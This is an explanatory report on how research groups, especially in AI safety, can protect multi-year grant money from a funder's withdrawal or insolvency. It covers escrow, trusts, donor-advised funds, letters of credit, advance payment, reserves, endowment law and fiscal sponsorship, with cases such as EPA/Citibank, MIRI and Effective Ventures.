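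### When the bank works for the funder

The largest recent test of grant money held at a bank began when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded $20 billion for clean energy to eight organisations under a 2022 law and placed the money in accounts at Citibank. After the change of administration, the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, froze the money and then terminated the grants (Phillis, 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*). He alleged mismanagement and possible fraud. The organisations denied it and sued both the agency and the bank.

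In April 2025, a district judge ordered Citibank to resume payments. Three appeals judges overturned that order in September, and the full court restored it in August 2026. By then, Chemnick and Guillén (2026) reported in *Biden’s flagship ‘green bank’ program may soon be back*, about $17 billion had sat unused for a year and a half. The organisations still couldn't withdraw it, because the court had put the payment part of the order on hold. On 2 November, the EPA and Citibank asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.*

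Citibank was the government's financial agent, so no neutral party held the organisations' grant money. The organisations are winning so far mainly because the appeals court thought Congress had required the EPA to make these grants, as Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* explains. A research group with a private funder has no such law to rely on. It would need a contract under which the bank owes duties to the group as well as to the funder, and under which an accusation alone doesn't stop payment.

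One grantee, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn some of its money before the hold began. In October 2026 the court confirmed that the hold didn't apply to that money. When a funder turns hostile, money already in the grantee's own account is easier to use than money it has yet to withdraw, even if it has an equal legal right to both.

### Trusts, donor-advised funds and letters of credit

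In an irrevocable trust, the funder gives money to a trustee, who must use it for the purpose stated in the trust document. The trustee holds legal title, and the research group or charitable purpose gets the benefit. If the funder later goes bankrupt, its estate therefore gets none of the money unless the funder kept an interest in it or the estate can claw back the original transfer. A funder can in principle be its own trustee, because a bankrupt trustee's estate takes only legal title to trust money, without the benefit. But an outside trustee avoids the risk that the funder mixes the trust money with its own, which may leave the group unable to show which money is in the trust.

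A trust suits a ten-year program better than an escrow does, because a trustee can use judgment. If the research group breaks up in year four, for example, the trustee can support its best researchers elsewhere. A trust costs more, perhaps 1% of its assets a year. A revocable trust offers little protection, because the funder can take the money back and the funder's creditors can generally claim it.

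A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity called the sponsor. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the sponsor legally controls the money once it is donated, and the donor can only advise on investments and grants. The funder can't take the money back, and it stays out of the funder's estate, again apart from clawback. However, the funder can recommend a different grantee next year, so the money is committed to charity but not to any particular research group. A sponsor can instead set up a fund that pays only one named organisation, and tax law doesn't count such a fund as donor-advised.

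The sponsor can also refuse a recommendation. In 2026, large sponsors linked to investment firms froze grants to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after federal prosecutors charged the group, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving* page. InvestmentNews' *Multimillion-dollar donor-advised fund lawsuit puts spotlight on control risks* reports that a donor's son says the sponsor WaterStone rejected his recommendations for a $21 million fund. WaterStone says it is following the original donor's wishes.

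Sponsors can go bankrupt too. The National Heritage Foundation, a sponsor in Virginia, filed for bankruptcy in 2009 after losing a $6.2 million lawsuit (*National Heritage Foundation Files for Bankruptcy After Court Orders Payout*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2009). More than 9,000 donors had set up funds there, and Moneywise puts the amount lost to creditors at about $25 million. The donors had little recourse because such donors give up all right to the money when they donate it (Diaz, *Behrmann v. National Heritage Foundation*, 2011).

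With a standby letter of credit, the funder keeps its money and a bank promises to pay if the funder doesn't. To collect, the group presents the documents named in the letter, usually including a signed statement that the funder missed a payment. The bank pays from its own funds, so the funder's bankruptcy normally doesn't stop payment. The bank then tries to recover the money from the funder, often from collateral.

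These letters of credit often run for only a year at a time, so the group should be able to draw the full amount if the bank declines to renew. They also don't entirely prevent clawback. In 1987, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt buyer's estate recover from an oil supplier that a bank had paid under one. The day before the bankruptcy, the bank had issued the letter, backed by the buyer's collateral, to cover a debt the buyer already owed.

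| Arrangement | Who owns the money | What the funder's estate gets | Can the funder change its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | Funder, until each payment | All unpaid money | Yes, unless a contract prevents it |
| Payment in advance | Grantee | Nothing | No, unless the grantee breaks the terms |
| Escrow | Funder often keeps title; grantee has a conditional right | Any right to leftover money | No, unless it controls the conditions |
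| Irrevocable trust | Trustee, for the grantee or purpose | Nothing, unless the funder kept an interest | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Sponsor | Nothing | It can't take the money back, but can recommend another grantee |
| Letter of credit | Bank, until it pays | The funder's own money, less the bank's collateral | Not before the letter expires |

The third column leaves out clawback, which can apply to any of these arrangements.

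### Grants paid in advance

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, received cryptocurrency from an anonymous investor and sold it for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor got the timed release of an escrow without an escrow agent, because MIRI held the money itself.

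The early payment turned out to be very valuable because the gift was in MKR, a token whose price fell roughly 90% by the end of 2022. If the donor had kept the tokens and sold some each year, the later instalments would probably have been much smaller, even if the donor had been just as willing to pay. The spending limit also had a disadvantage, since MIRI couldn't spend faster in a crisis without the donor's consent.

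A large gift also makes hiring easier. MIRI expected to hire much more confidently after receiving $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from another donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Public grant records often don't show whether a funder pays in advance. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million "over three years" for MIRI in 2017, which could mean one payment or several. Escrow seems to be rare for AI safety research grants.

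### A five-year example

Suppose the funder that promised $2 million a year has a 10% chance each year of failing or leaving, and never pays again once it stops. If it pays yearly, the group is sure of the first payment, has a 90% chance of the second, an 81% chance of the third and so on. The expected total over five years is $2 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or about $8.2 million.

If the funder pays in advance, the group receives all $10 million. The funder has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of stopping within two years. If it simply withdraws, the group keeps everything. In the worst case, every failure is an insolvency and the estate recovers all payments from the last two years, so the group keeps $8.1 million on average.

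That is no better than the $8.2 million from yearly payments, but the $8.2 million doesn't account for the estate reclaiming those payments too. The estate would recover $2 million if the funder failed in the first year and $4 million if it failed in any later year. This would cost the group about $1.4 million on average, leaving it with $6.8 million. The table shows the result for other chances of failure, in millions of dollars, counting only failures during the five years.

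| Chance of stopping each year | Yearly, all withdrawals | In advance, all withdrawals | Yearly, all insolvencies | In advance, all insolvencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Payment in advance protects a group better than yearly payment even when every failure is an insolvency, because the whole grant leaves the look-back period at once. Suppose the funder fails after thirty months. A group paid in advance has $5 million left, and the federal two-year look-back period has passed. A group paid yearly has received $6 million and spent $5 million, and the funder's estate can claim back the last two payments, which total $4 million.

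The advantage of being paid in advance shrinks with a four-year look-back period. If every failure is an insolvency and the funder has a 10% chance of failing each year, the group keeps an average of $6.6 million when paid in advance and $6.0 million when paid yearly. Both figures are pessimistic, because a grantee of an honest funder can usually keep money that the funder paid while solvent. That protection favors payment in advance, since a funder is more likely to be solvent at the start of a grant than just before it fails.

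But a large advance payment can make a lawsuit more likely. If the funder fails after eighteen months, the group paid in advance has $7 million left and faces a claim for $10 million. The group paid yearly has $1 million left and faces a claim for $4 million. Both are $3 million short of what they would need to repay, but an estate's lawyers would probably pursue the $10 million claim harder, and the group might have to freeze its $7 million in the meantime.

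### Costs to the funder

An escrow agent might charge a few thousand dollars a year, plus the cost of drafting the agreement. The lost investment return costs much more. When a funder pays the $10 million in advance, $8 million is unspent in the first year, then $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. If, for illustration, the funder could have earned 7% and the group earns 4% on safe investments, the difference costs $600,000 over the five years, or 6% of the grant. A letter of credit at an illustrative 1.5% a year would cost about $300,000 for the same amounts, if the bank didn't require the funder to set aside cash as collateral.

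A cheaper version keeps only the next year's $2 million in escrow and has the funder top it up each year. With a 10% chance of withdrawal each year, the expected total rises from $8.2 million to $8.9 million, and the idle money costs $240,000. More importantly, the group always has a year to find another funder, as it would under a twelve-month notice clause, but with that year's money already set aside.

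The funder also loses control over weak grantees. If the work has a 10% chance each year of turning out badly, this costs the funder an average of $1.8 million, or 18% of the grant, the same as with a pledge it can't cancel. In the example, paying in advance also adds $1.8 million to the group's expected funding if withdrawal is the only risk. On these numbers, paying in advance makes sense when the funder is more likely to withdraw than the work is to turn out badly. An escrow with an independent reviewer can give the funder back some control.

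Funding grants in full at the start can also leave less money for other applicants. In 2025 NIH increased the number of new research project grants it funded this way from 1,067 to more than 2,000, according to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). The success rate of applications fell from 19% to 13% on a similar overall budget, though a 13% rise in applications may explain part of the drop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Congress then capped the practice for 2026.

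Much of this loss comes from the changeover. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and 100 five-year grants of $1 million a year, of which 20 end each year. If it switches to payment in advance, it still owes $80 million to existing grantees in the first year, and the remaining $20 million pays for only 4 new grants instead of 20. It can make 8 new grants in the second year, 12 in the third, 16 in the fourth and 20 from then on. Unless it can draw on savings, the funder makes 40 fewer new grants over the first four years.

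When NIH funds a grant in full, it sets the money aside in its budget, but grantees generally draw it as they spend it. This protects them less than having the money in their own account would. By April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Tax rules generally require private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. A foundation with $200 million has to pay out roughly $10 million, so paying the whole grant in advance would meet its requirement for a year. Money in escrow may not count toward this requirement until the agent releases it. With the tax authority's approval, the foundation can instead count a set-aside, which is money reserved for a specific project and normally paid within five years. But the foundation still holds that money, so a set-aside alone doesn't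 protect the grantee.

### The risk of the bank

Advance payment replaces the risk that the funder will fail with the risk that whoever holds the money will fail. Silicon Valley Bank, which many technology companies and their investors used, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. Federal insurance covered $250,000 per depositor, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. A research group with $8 million there would have had $7.75 million uninsured.

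On Sunday the government announced that it would protect all deposits, and customers could use their money again on Monday. That was an emergency decision, and a grantee can't rely on it happening again. Without it, the group would have received part of its uninsured money fairly soon, then waited for regulators to sell the bank's assets before getting any more.

Companies that handle donations can fail too, with no deposit insurance to reduce the loss. A Colorado food bank lost access to nearly $28,000 when its online donation platform went bankrupt, according to Moneywise's *'They stole from us'*.

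If the group holds the money itself, its creditors may be able to claim it. A clear written restriction on the money's use can help protect it. When one New York charity failed, a court gave donors' restrictions priority over creditors' claims, according to the Long Island Community Foundation's *Gifts in Jeopardy*. Other states may not follow that rule.

To reduce the risk from a bank failure at little cost, the group or its agent can keep a few months' spending in bank accounts and put the rest into short-term US government debt, held in the group's name or in the agent's name for the group's benefit. If the institution holding those securities fails, they don't belong to its creditors, though getting them back may take time.

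## Reserves and endowments

A grantee with its own savings can survive the loss of any funder for as long as the savings last. How much it needs depends on how long it wants to work without new money. A program that costs $5 million a year needs $5 million for a one-year reserve, about $43 million for a fund that covers ten years and then runs out, and about $125 million for a permanent endowment.

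### The arithmetic

A group that may need its reserve next month has to keep it in cash or short-term government debt, which earn little after inflation. The size of the reserve is therefore the yearly cost times the number of years it must cover. A reserve of one year's expenses isn't right for every group. *A $162 Million Endowment and 15 Days of Cash* (Bomback, 2026) recommends three to six months of expenses for everyday needs, plus a reserve as large as the group's biggest gift or contract. By that rule, a group with a yearly budget of $5 million, $4 million of it from one funder, would need between $5.25 million and $6.5 million.

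Even a one-year reserve can make a big difference. A ten-year program with four renewals, each 90% likely, has only a 66% chance of finishing if one missed renewal closes it. Suppose the program has a year's reserve and, for illustration, a 60% chance of finding a new funder within that year. The chance of closing at each renewal then falls to 4%, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.96⁴, or 85%, provided that the program refills the reserve after using it. If the program never needs the reserve, the $5 million can pay for an eleventh year.

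A ten-year fund needs less than $50 million because the unspent part earns a return. If C is the yearly cost, r the real return (the return after inflation) and n the number of years, the fund needs

C × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

At a 3% real return, that comes to $42.7 million. The formula assumes the program draws its money at the end of each year. Drawing it at the start would add about $1.3 million.

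Costs may well rise faster than inflation. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder encourages grantees to consider larger budgets for computing and higher salaries. If costs grow at a rate g above inflation, the fund needs

C × (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ) / (r − g)

When g equals r, this becomes C × n / (1 + r). The table shows the size of a ten-year fund in millions of dollars.

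| Cost growth above inflation | 1% real return | 3% real return | 5% real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 42.7 | 38.6 |
| 5% a year | 59.3 | 53.0 | 47.6 |
| 10% a year | 74.9 | 66.4 | 59.2 |

Over ten years, misjudging salaries can do more damage than misjudging investment returns. But these figures assume a steady return, and market returns vary. If the $42.7 million fund loses 30% in its first year, it runs out of money in the seventh. The same loss in the tenth year leaves the program only $1.6 million short, because it has already spent most of the fund. A fund with an end date should therefore keep at least the next few years' spending in safe assets.

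A permanent endowment pays out a fixed share of its value each year, called the spending rate. The sum needed is the yearly cost divided by the spending rate, so a cost of $5 million a year requires $167 million at 3%, $125 million at 4% or $100 million at 5%. To keep its value, the fund has to earn at least the spending rate after inflation. If costs grow faster than inflation, the sum needed becomes C / (r − g), where C is the yearly cost, r is the real return and g is the yearly growth in costs after inflation. With a real return of 4%, cost growth of 1% a year raises the sum from $125 million to $167 million and growth of 3% raises it to $500 million, while no endowment is large enough if costs grow by 4% or more.

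### The rules for endowments

American law defines an endowment more narrowly than most people do. According to Adler & Colvin's *An Introduction to the Law of Endowments* (2017), virtually every state has adopted the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under UPMIFA, an endowment is money that a charity can't spend all at once because of the terms of the gift. Money that the charity's own board sets aside doesn't count, even if it's labeled an endowment in the accounts, and the board can decide to spend it.

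Self-imposed endowment, or quasi-endowment, makes up perhaps a quarter to a third of what people call endowment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Universities Hit by US Funding Drain Have Legal Means to Recover*. The share is uncertain, and Horwitz (2023), in *Use of Restricted Assets During a Crisis*, cites estimates for universities that range from 12% to 55%.

Before UPMIFA, a charity could spend an endowment's gains but could not spend the fund below the original value of the gifts. When the dot-com crash pushed many funds below that line, lawyers disagreed about whether charities could spend anything from them. Some charities risked getting nothing for years from money that donors had meant to help them every year. Others could keep spending interest and dividends, which tempted them to buy investments with high income and poor growth.

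UPMIFA replaced the fixed limit with a test of prudence. The charity must consider how long the fund should last, its purposes, the economy, inflation, expected returns, its other resources and its investment policy. If a $125 million endowment falls to $100 million, the charity can still spend $4 million, or even the full $5 million if it has good reasons. States can add a rule that spending more than 7% of the fund's value in a year, averaged over at least three years, is presumed imprudent unless the charity shows otherwise, but Kansas left this rule out.

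A ten-year fund can also be an endowment in the legal sense. It spends nearly 12% of its value in the first year, which would look reckless in a permanent fund. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in its comments that higher spending is necessary and prudent when a donor wants a fund to last for a fixed term. But the gift document has to state the term, because the word "endowment" on its own creates a permanent fund.

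### Emergencies and creditors

A group with a large endowment can still run short of cash. The Pittsburgh Symphony had an endowment of about $162 million in August 2025, equal to 3.6 years of spending, but Bomback calculates that its cash would have lasted about 15 days.

A research group that depends partly on an endowment and partly on grants could have the same problem. For example, a group with a $5 million annual budget might get $1.6 million from a $40 million permanent endowment and $3.4 million from one funder. If the funder leaves, raising the endowment's payout from 4% to 7% provides $2.8 million, which still leaves the group $2.2 million short. Covering the whole budget would take 12.5% of the endowment each year, which is hard to defend as prudent for a permanent fund.

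Davis Wright Tremaine's *Accessing Charitable Endowment Funds* (2020) also suggests asking to have the restriction lifted or borrowing against the endowment. A donor can agree in writing to lift a restriction. If the donor has died or won't agree, the charity generally has to ask a court and notify the state's attorney general. During the pandemic, some charities argued that they should be allowed to use their endowments to avoid insolvency, but Horwitz found that regulators mostly refused to let them lift restrictions on their own. Massachusetts's attorney general told charities to consider new donations, government aid, relief grants and loans before asking to change a restriction.

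*Is the Endowment for Us?* (Horwitz, 2026) defends the refusals. Horwitz argues that the money belongs to a purpose, which the law protects even when doing so conflicts with a particular charity's survival. She also thinks existing law nearly always gives charities enough tools. That may be true of a university with many funds and a legal department, but a small group could easily run out of cash before a court case ends. The easiest solution is for the donor to write an emergency clause into the gift, such as one letting the group spend up to 20% of the fund in any year after it loses its largest other funder. Adding the clause costs almost nothing when the gift is made and may be impossible once the donor has gone.

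Restrictions do help against a group's own creditors, including an estate with a clawback claim, who can reach an unrestricted reserve much more easily. Lightcone probably kept about half of its FTX money because it had so little left to pay with, and a group with a full year's reserve couldn't expect the same terms. A group that borrows against its endowment gives up some of the protection, since the lender can take the collateral if the group doesn't repay.

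### Endowments in the donor's own shares

Many large donors hold most of their wealth in one company's shares. If a donor gives a research group $125 million of those shares and the group keeps them, an 80% fall in the share price leaves $25 million. At a 4% spending rate, the group can then spend $1 million a year instead of $5 million. The donor couldn't make up the difference, because they would have lost most of their own fortune in the same fall. The Packard Foundation, which held mainly Hewlett-Packard and Agilent shares, shrank from about $13 billion at the height of the dot-com boom to about $5 billion in 2002, and cut its grants and staff.

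UPMIFA requires charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances make it better not to. A charity must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep donated property. It may consider whether selling would discourage the donor from giving again, but it can't keep the property solely for the donor's benefit. These rules matter now because KQED reports that Anthropic's founders and staff are preparing to give away large amounts of stock.

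Selling is fairly cheap. An American public charity normally pays no tax on the gain, and brokers' fees are small. A large block might sell at a discount, and at an illustrative 2% this would cost $2.5 million, or half a year of the program. A 10% chance of an 80% fall is an expected loss of $10 million. If the shares tripled instead, the group would miss that gain, but the donor would be richer and the group would need the money less. MIRI avoided a large loss by selling a gift of cryptocurrency early, before it lost about 90% of its value. If the company has only recently listed, however, the group may have to wait several months before it can sell.

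Diversifying across the stock market may not protect an AI safety group enough, because AI companies make up a good part of the market. One commenter quoted by Chen has heard Anthropic employees say that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Inflation-protected government bonds avoid most of that risk, but if they yield 2% after inflation, a permanent income of $5 million a year requires an endowment of $250 million, twice the earlier figure.

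### Whether reserves helped in 2008 and 2020

Studies of past crises give weaker support for reserves than one might expect. The most detailed recent one, *Examining Nonprofit Financial Condition and Resiliency Strategies in Response to COVID-19* (Hoang, Maher and Nkrumah, 2024), surveyed nonprofits in Nebraska and Iowa in May and October 2020. It matched some of the answers to 2019 tax records, including those from 63 of the 249 groups that answered in October.

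Groups with larger reserves were less likely to report strain on their budgets. An increase of about one step on a five-step scale, such as from 1–3 months of reserves to 4–6 months, was associated with a 13-point lower chance of strain. Groups with larger reserves were also less likely to have received government aid, presumably because they needed it less. Hoang and colleagues conclude that reserves make service cuts less likely, but their regressions show no significant link between reserves and cuts to services or supplies. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, and it couldn't include groups that had already closed.

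In the 2007–09 recession, larger nonprofits with more capacity reportedly had more freedom in choosing how to respond, according to work by Mosley and colleagues. That finding doesn't show that they were more likely to survive, and large groups differ from small ones in many ways besides savings. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Endowments Aren't Blank Checks* notes that the value of endowments plummeted along with most other assets in that recession, so they were less help than usual.

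The pandemic is a poor test of how well reserves protect nonprofits, because many received emergency aid. More than 60% of social service and arts nonprofits got federal loans that could turn into grants, according to The Conversation's *Pandemic aid helped nonprofits, but many are still struggling*. Candid's *Nonprofits fared better in 2020 than first anticipated, survey finds* (2021) reports that many leaders whose nonprofits did better than they had feared credited extra money from funders and government. The Montana Conservation Corps was seven weeks from bankruptcy in April 2020 but survived. By 2023 it had saved $600,000, enough to cover only about three weeks of its $11 million budget, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Often Live on the Fiscal Brink* (2023).

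A research group that loses its main funder in an ordinary year can't expect a government rescue, so its own savings should matter more. The closest case is an arts organisation in Oklahoma that told Stanford Social Innovation Review its reserves had carried it through the death of a donor and the loss of corporate funding. That is only one group's account, but it describes the same kind of loss.

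### Institutes that live on savings

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton opened with a $5 million gift from Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who had sold their department store shortly before the 1929 crash. Its permanent professors have no teaching duties and don't depend on grants. Albert Einstein was free to spend his last two decades there on a unified theory of physics that never worked. The physicist Richard Feynman thought this much freedom could be harmful, because people who ran out of ideas had no students or experiments to prompt new ones.

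The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's endowment comes largely from the 1985 sale of its donor's company, Hughes Aircraft, for about $5 billion. The institute supports biologists for seven years at a time (formerly five) and reviews their work before renewing. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers and explored more new topics, but they also had more flops. The institute picks people it expects to do well, which may explain part of the difference. A permanent fund with periodic reviews like the institute's can pay for long projects without guaranteeing any scientist support for life.

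Among AI safety groups, MIRI is unusually open about its savings. It aims to hold at least two years of spending so that it can hire and start projects "with long time horizons" (MIRI, 2025). It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, against a target of $16 million. Earlier gifts had let it go six years without a fundraiser, and it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year for most of that time (MIRI, 2024). Its savings let it scale back technical research during those years and move to public communication and policy without first having to persuade a grantmaker.

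MIRI eventually had to ask for donations. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, including $1.6 million in matching money. It expected to spend much of 2026 raising more, until two donors gave it another $12.9 million. MIRI says these gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. If it spends about $8 million a year, as it projected for 2026, its reserves will last more than three years.

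Other groups have much less. Forethought, which studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It asked for $3.9 million to expand and keep operating until June 2027. Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million to get through 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

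### Spending now or later

The main argument against large savings is that powerful AI may arrive before anyone spends them. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One reason it gives is that AI could transform the world within the next few years. It also expects new donors and wants groups to be ready for them, so it thinks money received today is worth more than money received in two years. Good Ventures also wants to spend its assets faster, according to GiveWell (2025).

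A permanent endowment fits badly with this view, because only $5 million of the $125 million pays for research in the first year. Spending the $125 million over ten years would pay for a program of $14.7 million a year, almost three times the size.

How much that matters depends on how long the work will stay useful. AI might make a research program irrelevant by solving its problem, or by creating a world in which the answer comes too late. The table assumes a fixed chance of this each year and shows how many useful years of a $5 million program each fund pays for on average. The last column is the endowment's extra cost, $82 million, divided by the extra useful years it provides.

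| Chance each year that the work stops being useful | Ten-year fund | Permanent endowment | Cost of each extra useful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.1 years | 50 years | $2 million |
| 5% | 8.0 years | 20 years | $7 million |
| 10% | 6.5 years | 10 years | $24 million |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 5 years | $153 million |

A permanent endowment breaks even with paying for each year as it comes if the work has about a 4% chance each year of no longer being useful, which means it stays useful for 25 years on average. At that rate, an extra useful year costs $5 million either way. Someone who expects powerful AI within ten years should therefore not pay for a permanent endowment, unless the leftover money could do a lot of good elsewhere.

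This argument is much weaker against a reserve of a year or two. Coefficient says that groups need time to hire and make plans, and its recent multi-year grant recommendations include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Large grants also save grantmakers' time, which *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes as the main shortage. Adding a reserve to a grant takes far less of that time than investigating the same group again every year.

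A second objection to a permanent fund is that it removes an outside check on quality. A weak group with an endowment may never have to convince a funder, as it would fairly soon if it had only a one-year reserve. Regular outside reviews, like those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, reduce this problem if the gift document lets the reviewers move the money to another group. A ten-year fund also helps, because the group knows it will have to ask for money again.

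Donors may also pass over a group with savings, since its need looks less urgent. Lightcone could tell donors that it might close without their help, but a group with two years' spending saved can't honestly say that. However, Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which already had more than a year's spending saved. Some funders pay for reserves directly. The Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* describes how the fund invited 37 grantees to apply for help building them. Most had budgets under $5 million and less than six months' spending saved. Publishing a target, as MIRI does, lets donors see when a group has enough.

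The case for saving is strongest if AI progress stalls. Coefficient has warned that much of its expected future money depends on "extremely volatile assets", according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. If AI companies lose most of their value, many safety funders will have less to give. One of Chen's commenters thinks a crash would probably also mean that self-improving AI is much further away. Safety research would then have to continue for longer just as its funders became poorer. A group can prepare by holding two or three years of spending outside AI shares, which is $10 million to $15 million for a group that spends $5 million a year.

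## Fiscal sponsors and host institutions

Many small research projects aren't legal entities, so they can't hold savings, employ anyone or sign a grant agreement. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that does these things for a project, or that receives grants and passes them on. A university does much the same for an institute on its campus. A good host can keep a team together after the team's funder fails, but a hosted team depends on the host's finances and decisions as well as the funder's.

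### Two forms of sponsorship

American lawyers call the two common forms Model A and Model C, after a book by the lawyer Gregory Colvin. In Model A, the project is part of the sponsor. Its leader becomes the sponsor's employee or volunteer, and the sponsor has complete authority to run the project and spend its money, according to Adler & Colvin's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012). In Model C, the project is a separate person or organisation. The sponsor collects donations and grants them to the project, which hires its own staff and handles its own taxes and debts. In both models, the donations belong to the sponsor when they arrive, according to *The Models*, a summary of Colvin's book.

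| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | Sponsor | Project |
| Who owns the money | Sponsor, usually restricted to the project | Sponsor until it makes a grant, then the project |
| Who owes a clawback | Sponsor | Sponsor, but the estate can also pursue the project |
| If the project fails | Sponsor has to pay the project's debts | Project's own creditors bear the loss |
| If the sponsor fails | Staff lose their employer, and the project may lose all its money | Staff keep their jobs, but the project may lose money it hasn't yet received |

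In Model A, a clawback claim falls on the sponsor even if only one project used the money. The FTX estate's lawsuit over Lightcone's grants named CFAR for this reason. A Model C sponsor would find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that it was only a conduit, because under American tax rules, a sponsor is supposed to keep discretion and control over donations.

Model A suits individual researchers, who might otherwise have to repay a grant personally. The sponsor pays them a salary for their work, and a failed funder's bankruptcy estate would have little claim to that salary.

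### What the fee buys

Sponsors typically keep 5% to 15% of what a project raises, with the higher rates mostly in Model A. At 10%, a project that raises $2 million a year would pay $200,000. In return, a Model A sponsor usually provides employment, payroll, benefits, insurance, bookkeeping and audited accounts, according to OpenGrants, a website about grant funding.

In a crisis, the main benefit of a fiscal sponsor is speed. Setting up a new American charity and getting its tax exemption can take many months, while a sponsor with a working payroll can hire a stranded team in weeks. Open Collective Foundation, an American sponsor, could take in a volunteer group in as little as a week, according to *2023 Network Announcements and Reflections*, a post on the forum of the nonprofit Code for America. But the foundation charged its 8% fee on any money the group brought with it. A team that moved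 with $500,000 would have paid $40,000, so it's worth asking a new sponsor to waive the fee on money the team already has.

An independent nonprofit can also use a sponsor as a backup. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship in Challenging Times* suggests that a nonprofit under threat consider moving some programs, and possibly its reserves, into a Model A project at a sponsor. A group that already expects a clawback claim needs legal advice before doing this, because moving money out of a creditor's reach can be a fraudulent transfer.

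### Effective Ventures

By November 2022, the two Effective Ventures charities hosted about a dozen projects. Several worked on AI, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Forethought. Others gave careers advice, raised money for global health or ran conferences at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The British charity's income rose from £19 million in the year to June 2021 to £141 million the following year, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

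The charities' management hadn't kept up. Robinson, who became the American charity's chief executive in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that neither charity had a chief executive before FTX collapsed. In mid-2022 they had one in-house lawyer between them, who had just started. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not paid, so in effect they were spending unrestricted money that the charities hadn't allocated to any project. The charities had no clear process for handling a project that ran out of money, so an unpaid promise to one project reduced the funds that all the projects shared.

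The FTX estate's claim also affected the charities as a whole. The projects didn't have to pay for the $26.8 million settlement out of new donations, but it still affected them indirectly. For months, staff on every project needed approval before speaking publicly about FTX, because a careless remark by one person could create legal trouble for all the projects. The Mintz investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000. Even after the charities hired chief executives, their boards met twice a week for many months, which left little time to supervise individual projects.

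The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reports that the trustees acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, for example by setting aside the FTX money the charity still held. It also reports that the charity hadn't followed or regularly reviewed its own financial policies as it grew. Two trustees had roles connected with FTX's foundation, and it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for, but the Commission found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests. The inquiry lasted seventeen months and affected every project in the charity, including those that had taken no FTX money.

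Sharing a legal entity exposes each project to legal claims against the others. Suppose each of twelve projects has a 2% chance a year, a figure invented for illustration, of attracting a serious claim. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, so a project in the group would face a crisis about once in five years instead of once in fifty on its own. Sharing helps the project that attracted the claim, because the group has more money to pay it, but hurts the other eleven. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that a project's misconduct can also endanger the sponsor's tax exemption if the sponsor failed to supervise the project.

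In late 2023 the charities decided to make all their projects independent. According to Robinson, most of the projects wanted to leave, and they differed widely in how much risk they were willing to take. He also thought a large pool of money attracts lawsuits. However, some project leaders told him during the crisis that joining had been a good choice, and outside groups kept asking to join. He still thinks sponsors are useful, but that starting a new one would be better than repairing this one.

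Effective Ventures expected the separation to take one to two years. Giving What We Can left in August 2024 and GovAI in November. Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers, left between February and April 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, a grantmaker, planned to leave together by July 2025. They missed that date, and *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre's review of 2025, says the Centre was still part of Effective Ventures. In the British charity's latest accounts, which its trustees signed in January 2026, the trustees expect it to wind down "in 2026 or beyond".

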